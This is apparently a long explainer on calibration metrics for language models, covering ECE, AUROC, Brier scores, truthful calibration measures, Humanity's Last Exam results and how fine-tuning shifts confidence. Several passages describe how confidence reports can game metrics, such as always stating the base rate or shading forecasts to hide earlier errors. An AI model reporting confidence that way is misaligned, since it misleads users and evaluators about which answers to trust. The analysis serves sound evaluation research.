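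For Extreme, the gap is 0.09 on easy questions and 0.29 on hard ones, so its ECE is 0.19. Honest's AUROC is calculated by comparing each of its 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher report in 1,575 pairs, and the two reports tie in 750. Counting each tie as half gives 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.8125.

| Reporter | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
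|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.150 |
| Extreme | 0.19 | 0.8125 | 0.196 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| Hedger | 0.29 | 0.8125 | 0.244 |
| Sure | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.363 |

Flat and Honest both get a perfect ECE, because ECE doesn't depend on whether the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. Extreme and Hedger get the same AUROC as Honest, because AUROC doesn't depend on whether the reported confidence matches how often the answers are right. Of the three metrics, only the Brier score ranks Honest above all the others.

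### Reporting the base rate

The easiest way to get a good ECE is to estimate the base rate and report it on every question. A model needs only that one number, which it could learn from a practice test. On the 100 answers above, this strategy gets the same ECE as honest reporting, and on a new test it usually gets a better one.

If the model takes another test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, luck will push its accuracy in each group a little above or below the expected rate. Honest's ECE will average about 0.042 and Flat's about 0.031. Honest's is higher because ECE counts the deviations on easy and hard questions separately, while Flat gives every question the same confidence, so good luck on the easy questions can cancel out bad luck on the hard ones. Even a reporter that always says 0.62, which is uninformative and slightly too high, averages about 0.035, a better score than Honest's.

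Expected calibration error (ECE) can be much lower for a forecaster who always says 0.5 than for one who reports the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which every question has a different true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the test grows, averaging about 0.004 on 10,000 questions. The forecaster who reports every true probability exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3 on a test of any length. This is because each honest report is a different number and so forms its own group, whose accuracy is either 0 or 1 and therefore differs from the report by at least 1/3.

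Even tiny differences between reports can have this effect. If Honest's 0.9s and 0.3s each varied in the sixth decimal place, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.30, slightly worse than Hedger's.

Graders avoid this by grouping nearby reports into bins, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. Hedger's ECE is 0.29 if 0.51 and 0.49 are in separate bins and 0.10 if they share one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice.

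Binning doesn't remove the incentive to report a constant either. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE, with or without bins, and for the other known measures of calibration. This is because some groups may be overconfident and others underconfident, and merging them lets the gaps cancel. For example, Extreme's reports average 0.5, and replacing them all with 0.5 would cut the ECE from 0.19 to 0.10 but lose all the information in them.

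Confidence numbers can have a respectable ECE without carrying any information about which answers are right. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, compares six ways of getting confidence from the open model Qwen3-32B on four text classification datasets, with random confidence numbers as a baseline. The random numbers had an average ECE of 0.223, better than five of the six real methods, though their AUROC was 0.482, about what chance would give.

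### Truthful, complete and sound

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a name for the property that ECE lacks. A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. This is the same condition that makes a scoring rule proper.

Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a measure that gives everyone zero has it. A useful calibration measure must also meet two other conditions:

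- It is complete if the error of calibrated reports shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.
- It is sound if the error of miscalibrated reports does not.

ECE on a limited set of report values and the Brier score are both sound, but only ECE is complete and only the Brier score is truthful. Honest is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score stays near 0.15 however long the test is, because some of its answers will always be wrong. A proper score therefore measures more than calibration.

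Whether a measure can have all three properties depends on what the forecaster knows when making each report. In the batch setting, the forecaster makes every report before learning any outcome. A fixed test set matches this setting if the model gets no feedback between questions. In the sequential setting, the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next report, like someone forecasting tomorrow's weather every day.

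Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure with all three properties for the batch setting, called averaged two-bin calibration error. It works as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off between 0 and 1 at random, and split the reports into those below it and the rest.
2. In each of the two groups, add up the differences between report and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of questions.
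4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

Luck adds the same expected amount to this score however the reports group the answers, because an answer with chance p of being right always contributes p(1 − p) before the division in step 3. A reporter therefore can't reduce the effect of luck by merging groups, as Flat does to beat Honest on ECE.

Even a perfectly truthful calibration measure can't replace a proper score. If a test consists of 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool, half of it easy and half hard, the expected two-bin error is 0.0015 for Honest and 0.0024 for Flat. With 10,000 questions, both errors are a hundred times smaller and the gap between them almost disappears. This has to happen with any complete measure, because Flat is calibrated too. The expected Brier scores of Honest and Flat differ by 0.09 on a test of any size.

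### Repairing the record

A forecaster who learns outcomes while still making forecasts can also use new forecasts to hide old errors. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, describes this temptation in *Calibration tools & perverse incentives* on Minding Our Way. He kept a book of personal predictions and practised with Calibration Game, a phone app that plots how often predictions at each confidence level come true.

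When too few of the predictions marked 80% had come true, Soares was tempted to mark near-certain predictions as 80% too. For example, if only five of ten such predictions had come true, adding ten with a 95% chance would bring the share that came true to about 72%. The graph would look better, even though each new report was less honest than reporting 95%. Soares found this hard to resist when not paying attention, and doubted that more self-control was the answer. At the end of the post, Soares asks whether any game about calibration could always reward people for reporting what they believe.

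Haghtalab and colleagues describe a case where the same trick gives a perfect result. In a weather version of their example, rain follows a three-day cycle. It rains with probability 0.5 on the first day, never on the second, and always on the third. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. It will rarely rain on exactly half of the first days, so their ECE will usually be slightly above zero.

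A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 on the first day. If it rains, the forecaster says 0.5 again on the second day, knowing that it will be dry. If it doesn't rain, the forecaster says 0.5 on the third day, knowing that it will be wet. Rain then follows exactly half of the 0.5 forecasts, and the ECE is zero. But once in every cycle, the forecaster gives even odds on an outcome they know for certain.

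*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) answers Soares's question, at least for measures that are both complete and sound, by proving that no such measure can be exactly truthful in the sequential setting.

A simplified version of the proof uses a run of fair coin flips followed by an equally long run of flips that are certain to land heads. Very occasionally, every flip in the first run lands tails. An honest forecaster has then reported 0.5 many times without seeing a single head, and looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who notices this can keep reporting 0.5 during the second run, so that half of the 0.5 reports turn out to be heads.

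If the runs are long enough, a complete and sound measure must give the dishonest record a lower error than the honest one. A forecaster who lies only in this rare case therefore has a lower expected error than one who never lies. This version of the argument assumes that the measure ignores the order of the forecasts, but the full proof drops that assumption.

The advantage from lying can be extremely small. With ten flips, the run of tails happens once in 1,024 attempts, and longer runs are rarer. Haghtalab and colleagues had already found a measure under which an honest forecaster's error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible. It uses random subsets of the forecasts, so a forecaster can't know which old errors to cover up. Gokul and colleagues bring the multiple very close to 1 on long tests. Their method ignores small errors that luck could explain, then adds a small amount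 of squared error, the penalty used in the Brier score.

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found a similar conflict for measures that limit how much people can lose by acting on the forecasts. In the sequential setting, such a measure can't be both complete and truthful, although the conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain some random noise.

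For language models, the sequential results matter mainly when a model receives the outcomes of its earlier tasks, as in the series of coding contracts that Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered. In an ordinary test of knowledge, the bigger concern is that a model may just report the base rate.

### Scores that depend only on the order

AUROC gives no credit for reporting the base rate. Reporting the same confidence for every answer scores 0.5, whether the model is right 10% or 95% of the time. But AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so any change that preserves the order leaves the score the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that raises all its confidences by the same amount. A model could also halve every report, or rescale them all to between 0.98 and 0.99 in the same order, without changing its AUROC.

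On a large test, dishonest confidence reports can't improve AUROC, because no ranking scores higher than one that orders answers by their true chance of being right. But infinitely many other sets of numbers produce the same order and get the same score, so AUROC gives no reason to choose the honest ones.

The accuracy-rejection curve is another grade based on order. The grader rejects the answers with the lowest confidence first and plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. For Honest, accuracy starts at 60% and reaches 90% once the grader has rejected the 50 hard questions. Extreme and Hedger have the same curve.

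The curve is more useful than AUROC to someone with a fixed accuracy requirement. The previous section's sixth reporter, which was certain of 36 right answers, has an AUROC of 0.80, slightly below Honest's. But its curve reaches 100% accuracy once the grader rejects the other 64 answers, while Honest's never gets above 90% unless the grader rejects everything.

### When many reports tie

Language models often report the same few numbers, so the treatment of ties can change the results. AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking, which is the average result of breaking the tie at random. A model therefore wouldn't raise its score on average by adding random decimals to its reports. But rounding Hedger's reports to one decimal place would cut its AUROC from 0.8125 to 0.5.

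When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on SST-2, a set of short texts to label as positive or negative, the model used only eight different values. More than half of its reports were exactly 95%. The pattern was similar on their other three datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

With so few values, a user has few cut-offs to choose from. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of Qwen's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy had to move to the next available cut-off and reject 39.7% of the answers.

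Ties also complicate the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, a common single-number summary of the curve. If a model uses few distinct confidence values, the curve has only a few points, and the grader must choose whether to join them with straight lines or with steps that hold accuracy constant until the next cut-off. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the grader has rejected every answer.

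This choice has a large effect on the invented reporters' areas. Honest and Flat have areas of 0.85 and 0.80 with straight lines, but 0.75 and 0.60 with steps. Flat reports 0.6 for every answer, so a user could only reject its answers at random, and accuracy would stay around 60%. The straight line wrongly implies that rejecting half of them could raise accuracy to 80%.

In the tests with Qwen3-32B, the choice almost reversed the ranking of five methods:

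| Source of the confidence number | Share of reports in the five most common values | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 100% | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 93% | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 45% | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0% | 0.723 | 0.723 |

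Agreement among samples fell from first place to last. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so the points on their curve are close together, and the area was the same with or without straight lines between them. Merdjanovska and colleagues checked the code of several earlier studies and found that those studies had used straight lines, which favours methods with few distinct values.

They recommend steps as the standard. Steps can be a little harsh, though, because a user can reject only some of the tied answers. If a user rejected Honest's hard answers one by one at random, accuracy would rise gradually and the area would be about 0.81. Breaking ties at random would avoid both errors.

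The researchers also found a way to get finer reports with little extra computation. When a model writes "95", it has also computed a probability for every other digit it could have written. Using those probabilities to average over the possible digits increased the number of distinct confidence values Qwen gave on SST-2 from eight to 630. A user who needed 98% accuracy then had to reject only 28.1% of the answers. Across the four datasets, ECE only moved from 0.235 to 0.234 and AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670, so neither metric reflected much of the practical gain from having more cut-offs.

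### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent benchmark that reports calibration error. In its paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and outside contributors, each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another model, o3-mini, judges whether the answer is correct.

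The benchmark uses a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each group of reports, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE. Extreme's error would be 0.21 on this measure, compared with an ECE of 0.19.

The paper reports a calibration error of 89% for GPT-4o, which got 2.7% of the questions right, and 50% for GPT-5, which got 25.3% right. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists May 2026 results for several later models. In late November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%.

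These errors are easier to interpret next to a simple comparison. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which is in the last column:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 63.8% |
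| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 53.6% |
| Second on the leaderboard, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 53.5% |
| First on the leaderboard, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45.2% |

A model's calibration error can fall just because it gets more answers right. The error fell by 39 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but it would have fallen by about 23 points even if both models had always claimed 100% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error was hardly lower than it would have been if the model had claimed 100% on every answer. The top model's error of 39% is much lower than Gemini's, but only about 6 points lower than it would have been with the same constant claim.

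The second-placed model clearly did better, with a calibration error of 20%. But a model with its accuracy could get the same error by claiming about 66% confidence on every question. Claiming 46.5% every time would give it a lower error than any model on the leaderboard. The published numbers don't show whether the second-placed model's confidence reports help a user find its wrong answers, but an AUROC or Brier score would.

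Scale Labs describes a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is similar to its accuracy, which is a weaker condition than calibration. The backwards reporter from the previous section gives 0.3 on easy questions and 0.9 on hard ones, so its average confidence of 0.6 matches its 60% accuracy. The root-mean-square error would still detect the miscalibration, because it compares confidence with accuracy in each group.

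The way the developers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. They tested each question on several leading models and generally kept it only if those models failed. Suppose a model reports 0.9 on a large set of questions and gets 90% of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated on that set. If someone keeps only the questions it got wrong, the same reports look very overconfident. The effect is probably weaker for newer models that had no part in the selection. A high calibration error on this test therefore doesn't show that a model is equally overconfident on ordinary questions.

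Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want many more benchmarks to publish calibration results. They recommend reporting a calibration score next to every main result and adding a column for it to major leaderboards. They also want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings.

The recommendation doesn't specify which score to put in the column. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that predicting the overall accuracy every time can push ECE towards zero, and that the Brier score doesn't have this weakness. If leaderboards used ECE alone, a developer could get a nearly perfect result by training a model to always state its usual accuracy.

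### Reading the two together

ECE and AUROC are still useful for diagnosing a finished model, and both are easy to explain. An ECE of 0.19 means stated confidence differs from accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. An AUROC of 0.81 means a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one in about 81% of pairs, counting ties as half. A Brier score of 0.196 is much harder to interpret without knowing the base rate.

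Together, the two metrics distinguish all five reporters and show what is wrong with each. Extreme has a good AUROC and a poor ECE, so it needs rescaling. Flat has a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 0.5, so rescaling can't help it. In the Qwen3-32B tests, the random numbers' AUROC of 0.482 shows that they rank answers no better than chance, which can't be seen from their ECE of 0.223.

ECE and AUROC together are also harder to game than either metric alone. Distorting the confidence numbers without changing their order preserves AUROC but raises ECE. Giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right can keep ECE at zero but lowers AUROC. On a large test, a model can get the best possible value of both only by reporting each answer's true chance of being right, as far as it can tell the answers apart.

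Most real models fall short on both ECE and AUROC, and the two metrics don't show how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Extreme has the better AUROC and Flat has the better ECE. As before, Extreme has the better Brier score and Flat has the better log score. A developer choosing which model to release must decide how much Extreme's confident errors matter, and choosing a proper score makes that decision explicit.

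## How does fine-tuning change calibration, and does the answer depend on the metric?

Fine-tuning tends to make a model more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. This may damage only reliability (how closely confidence matches accuracy), which rescaling can repair. It may also damage resolution (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), which rescaling can't restore. Researchers use "calibration" for both properties, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about it even when their findings are consistent.

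### Three early studies

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model assigned to each option's letter as its confidence in that option. The large base models were well calibrated. A model tuned with human feedback looked badly overconfident, but setting its temperature to 2.5 corrected most of the overconfidence.

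Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each option by a number, the temperature, and then converts them back into probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.9 into 0.71. The order of the answers stays the same, so any problem this fixes was one of reliability.

In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared the model's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, before and after fine-tuning. It also used the probabilities of the option letters as the measure of confidence. ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. If the change was like the one Kadavath and colleagues had found, AUROC would have fallen little or not at all.

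In *Just Ask for Calibration*, also from 2023, Tian and colleagues asked tuned models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to state a probability. They compared the stated numbers with how often the model gave each answer when sampled repeatedly. The stated numbers were usually better calibrated, often with about half the ECE. But both measures came from models that were already tuned, so the comparison doesn't show that tuning improves stated confidence.

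The result also doesn't hold for every model. Kim and Kang used the same prompt with five small open models and found an average ECE of 0.433 for the stated numbers, compared with about 0.31 for the answer's token probabilities.

### Why base models are calibrated

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether base models are also calibrated when they write their own answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking a model each question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and marked the model correct if that group's answer was right.

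The team ran more than 650 such experiments on models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

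The proposed explanation starts with pretraining, which minimises the log score on text. The penalty for each actual next token is −ln of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that, on some set of questions, 70% of a model's answers to each question mean the same thing, but that shared answer is right on only 60% of the questions. Shifting probability from that answer to the others, so that it falls from 0.7 to 0.6 on every question, would cut the expected log penalty from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. When a model is miscalibrated in this way, a simple adjustment could therefore still reduce its loss.

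Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, with partial support from earlier theoretical work, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first token. It can do this only if it can tell, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove a weaker version of this step. They show that the adjustment is simple to represent if the model has that information, but not that training would find it.

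If this explanation is right, step-by-step reasoning should worsen calibration, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict at the start which answer it will reach. In the experiments, base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once and underconfident when they reasoned first. The team also trained small add-ons to predict a model's spread of final answers directly from the question. Base models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

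The underconfidence arises partly because the answer being graded is the model's most common one. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to each question reach the right answer and the rest scatter among wrong ones. The confidence is 0.6, which equals the chance that any single solution is right, but the most common answer is right nearly every time on such questions.

The explanation does not imply that models stay calibrated once developers stop training on the log score. The team compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned by imitation, and one tuned further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Imitation uses the same log score as pretraining, and the imitation-tuned model stayed fairly well calibrated, while the DPO model was much worse calibrated.

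These results all use a smoothed version of ECE, so they measure reliability. The theory likewise explains why a base model's confidence should match its accuracy on average, but not how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Three verdicts from one set of counts

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted the right and wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95. The number of wrong ones rose 10- to 35-fold after tuning.

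Those counts are enough to calculate two of the earlier metrics at a cut-off of 0.95. One is ordinary thresholded accuracy. The other is the weighted version, which charges 0.95 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.05 for withholding a right one, shown here per 100 answers. Each cell gives the base model's figure and then the tuned model's:

| Model | ECE | Thresholded accuracy | Weighted charge |
|---|---|---|---|
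| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 58% → 71% | 2.5 → 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 62% → 77% | 2.1 → 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 51% → 74% | 2.6 → 3.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 50% → 71% | 2.7 → 3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 61% → 77% | 2.4 → 9.5 |

Fine-tuning made all five models' calibration much worse as measured by ECE, but it raised their thresholded accuracy by 13 to 23 percentage points. The base models rarely reported confidence of 0.95 or higher, even when they were right, and thresholded accuracy counts every right answer below 0.95 as a mistake. The base version of Llama gave at least 0.95 to only 11% of its right answers, while the tuned version did so for 49%.

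The weighted charge and ECE changed in the same direction but by different amounts. Llama's ECE rose almost 15-fold, while its weighted charge rose by less than 50%. For a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.95, the two Qwen models worsened far more than Llama did.

The tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate. That drop would raise ECE even if their confidence had stayed the same, but it is too small to explain increases of 0.24 to 0.36, so most of the change must come from higher confidence.

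None of these three metrics shows whether tuning made the models worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In the tuned Llama, 49% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones had a confidence of 0.95 or more, so its confidence still carried a lot of information about which answers were right. A higher cut-off might have removed many of the confident errors, which would mean the loss was mainly in the scale of the confidence values rather than their ranking.

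Two other results suggest that resolution got worse too. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions with confident errors, the tuned models kept repeating the same false answer in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models and 0.51 in the tuned ones. The 0.51 may be too low, because the sampling concentrated on errors the model was already sure of, where samples are least likely to disagree.

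The team also tried five ways of catching confident errors without retraining, including cautious prompts and a cut-off on entropy. These methods removed no more than about 8% of the confident errors when allowed to lose at most 3% of right answers. Changing the training worked better. The team limited how far DPO can push a chosen reply ahead of its rivals, which cut confident errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35% compared with standard DPO. But the number of errors with confidence above 0.95 falls whenever confidence falls, so this drop alone doesn't show that the limited model ranks its answers any better.

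### Imitation against reinforcement

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data from seven tasks. One version learned by imitation, one by DPO, and one by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

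On multiple-choice and classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. On open questions, the model judged its own answer, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Averaged over the seven tasks, imitation improved both ranking, with AUROC rising from 0.806 to 0.879, and reliability, with ECE falling from 0.163 to 0.034. The paper's tables don't support the claim in its summary that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence. ECE fell to 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO. AUROC was almost unchanged with GRPO, at 0.809, and slightly worse with DPO, at 0.785.

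Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better answers. That explanation fits the averages for GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but not the results on TriviaQA, where accuracy barely moved and ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.191.

The paper also gives average confidence and accuracy for ten equal groups of answers on each task. These figures allow a rough calculation of reliability and resolution on TriviaQA without documents to consult:

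| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.2% | 0.255 | 0.829 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| After imitation | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.908 | 0.003 | 0.128 |
| After GRPO | 54.4% | 0.191 | 0.869 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
| After DPO | 53.3% | 0.172 | 0.851 | 0.036 | 0.100 |

All three kinds of training improved both reliability and resolution here. The starting model's reliability error was larger than its resolution, so always reporting the base rate would have given a better Brier score. Results differed on other tasks. For example, on AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, GRPO improved ECE from 0.132 to 0.108, but AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.700.

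The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this experiment can't show how reinforcement learning changes a base model. The training data also included examples of the model judging its own answers, with "Yes" after right ones and "No" after wrong ones. As the model learned to imitate these judgments, it was penalized by the log score of its confidence, a strictly proper scoring rule.

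GRPO used a different reward for the same judgements, giving 1 if the "Yes" or "No" was correct and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the probability of "Yes" and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so the best report is again 1 when the answer is more likely right than wrong and 0 when it isn't.

The GRPO-tuned model behaved almost exactly that way. On TriviaQA, its average confidence was 0.01 in a group of answers with 44% accuracy and 0.96 in the next group, with 67% accuracy. The starting model's confidence jumped much too early, between groups with 24% and 34% accuracy. GRPO moved the jump to about 50%, where its reward changes direction, but didn't smooth it out. So the experiment compares a proper score with an improper one at least as much as it compares imitation with reinforcement.

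One test separates the benefit of a better confidence scale from that of better ranking. Each model answered trivia questions and looked up documents only when its confidence was below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the starting model's look-up rate only from 25% to 31%, because few of its answers had confidence between those values. The imitation-tuned model's rate rose from 2% to 84%, so its users could choose how often it looked up documents. But when both models looked up documents for about 20% of questions, their accuracy rose by similar amounts, 8.3 points for the tuned model and 7.9 for the starting one.

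In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (August 2025), Bereket and Leskovec traced one source of overconfidence to the way GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, normally divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. Models trained this way to predict uncertain outcomes, such as the results of biology experiments, became overconfident. This overconfidence might not show up in AUROC at all, because AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores are ranked. Removing the division fixed the problem. PPO, another common reinforcement learning method, produced well-calibrated models on the same kind of task, so reinforcement learning doesn't always damage calibration.

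### When a study measures only order

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) also compared training methods on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using mathematics problems. One version was trained to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, and another was trained with GRPO. A third was trained with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

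Their confidence signal measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few likely tokens. ECE doesn't apply to it because it isn't a number from 0 to 1, and everything the paper calls calibration concerns ranking. The table shows how well the signal predicted, before any reasoning, whether the model would solve a problem. It also shows the accuracy of a majority vote among many finished solutions, and of a vote among only the most confident tenth of them. All figures are averages over four tests.

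| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| After imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| After GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| After distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The GRPO model had the worst confidence signal before reasoning and the most useful one afterwards. A study that measured confidence only before reasoning would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning from one that measured it only afterwards.

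An AUROC of 0.320 means the model was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail. Its confidence was still informative, since reversing the ranking would give an average AUROC of 0.680, the best of the four. Resolution doesn't depend on the signal's direction, so it would show this information, but adjusting a temperature wouldn't correct the reversed ranking. The exact averages are uncertain because two of the four tests have only 30 problems each.

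Li and colleagues found that the GRPO model's confidence became informative only after it had settled on an approach to the problem. The distilled model's confidence was useful early but sometimes misleading later. Averaging confidence over a whole solution mixes the informative parts with the rest. When the team used only the informative part of the GRPO model's solutions, a vote among the most confident 5% of them reached 63.5% accuracy.

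Supervised fine-tuning on a new task can also change how a model's confidence ranks its outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested twelve confidence scores on six models before and after fine-tuning on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. It measured the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if rejecting the least confident outputs works as well as rejecting the worst ones, and 0 if it works no better than rejecting at random. The ratio fell in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score and rose in 104, so the paper concludes that the direction of the change is unpredictable.

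Part of that near-even split looks like an artefact. Some of the twelve scores, such as entropy, rise when the model is less confident, and the paper didn't reverse them before calculating the ratio. For the model BART on reading comprehension, the ratio for average token probability rose by 0.626 and the ratio for average token entropy fell by 0.638. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the fall counts as a worsening. By average token probability alone, 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task improved.

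The results also depend on the starting point. Before fine-tuning, some of these models weren't really attempting the task, so their confidence meant little. When the comparison instead started after one pass through the training data, only two of the declines were statistically significant.

The prediction-rejection ratio depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it would miss a general rise in confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that average token probabilities rose during training, often on outputs that had not improved. Measuring the same models with a calibration error might have shown a much more consistent decline in calibration.

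### Changing the prompt along with the model

A before-and-after comparison usually changes more than the training. Researchers tend to give a base model a few worked examples to continue and a tuned model an instruction in chat format. Huang and colleagues checked how much this mattered by also giving tuned models the plain text that they had used for the base models. These are the numbers of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95:

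| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase. The counts weakly support that for Mistral, where about half of the extra errors remained without the chat format, but not for Qwen, where about a third remained, or Llama, where 15% did. Training clearly had an effect, since every tuned model still made at least four times as many confident errors as its base version, but the chat format had a larger effect on Qwen and Llama. The counts also depend on other details of the set-up, as tuned Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison and 924 in this one.

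Kim and Kang isolated the effect of the prompt by changing only the text before each answer. The token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the full prompt that had produced the answer, yet average ECE was 0.31 in both cases. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers by probability as well as the overall level of the probabilities.

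After rescaling each set of numbers separately, the Brier scores still differed, at 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the full prompt. A rescaling rule fitted in one context did badly in the other, raising the average Brier score by at least 0.049 and usually by more than 0.12.

No training took place between those measurements. But if a researcher tested a base model with a bare question and its tuned version with a detailed prompt, the same shift would make it look as though fine-tuning had turned an underconfident model into an overconfident one. Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction. Adding only a request for a short guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722.

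Using identical prompts for both models doesn't fully solve the problem, because training changes how a model responds to a prompt. Switching from the bare question to the full prompt changed the comparison between stated and token confidence about half as much in base models as in tuned ones. The switch improved the AUROC of the token probabilities in 9 of 20 cases for base models, compared with all 20 for tuned models. The figures for base models are also less certain, since three of the five base models gave usable replies to fewer than 40% of the questions.

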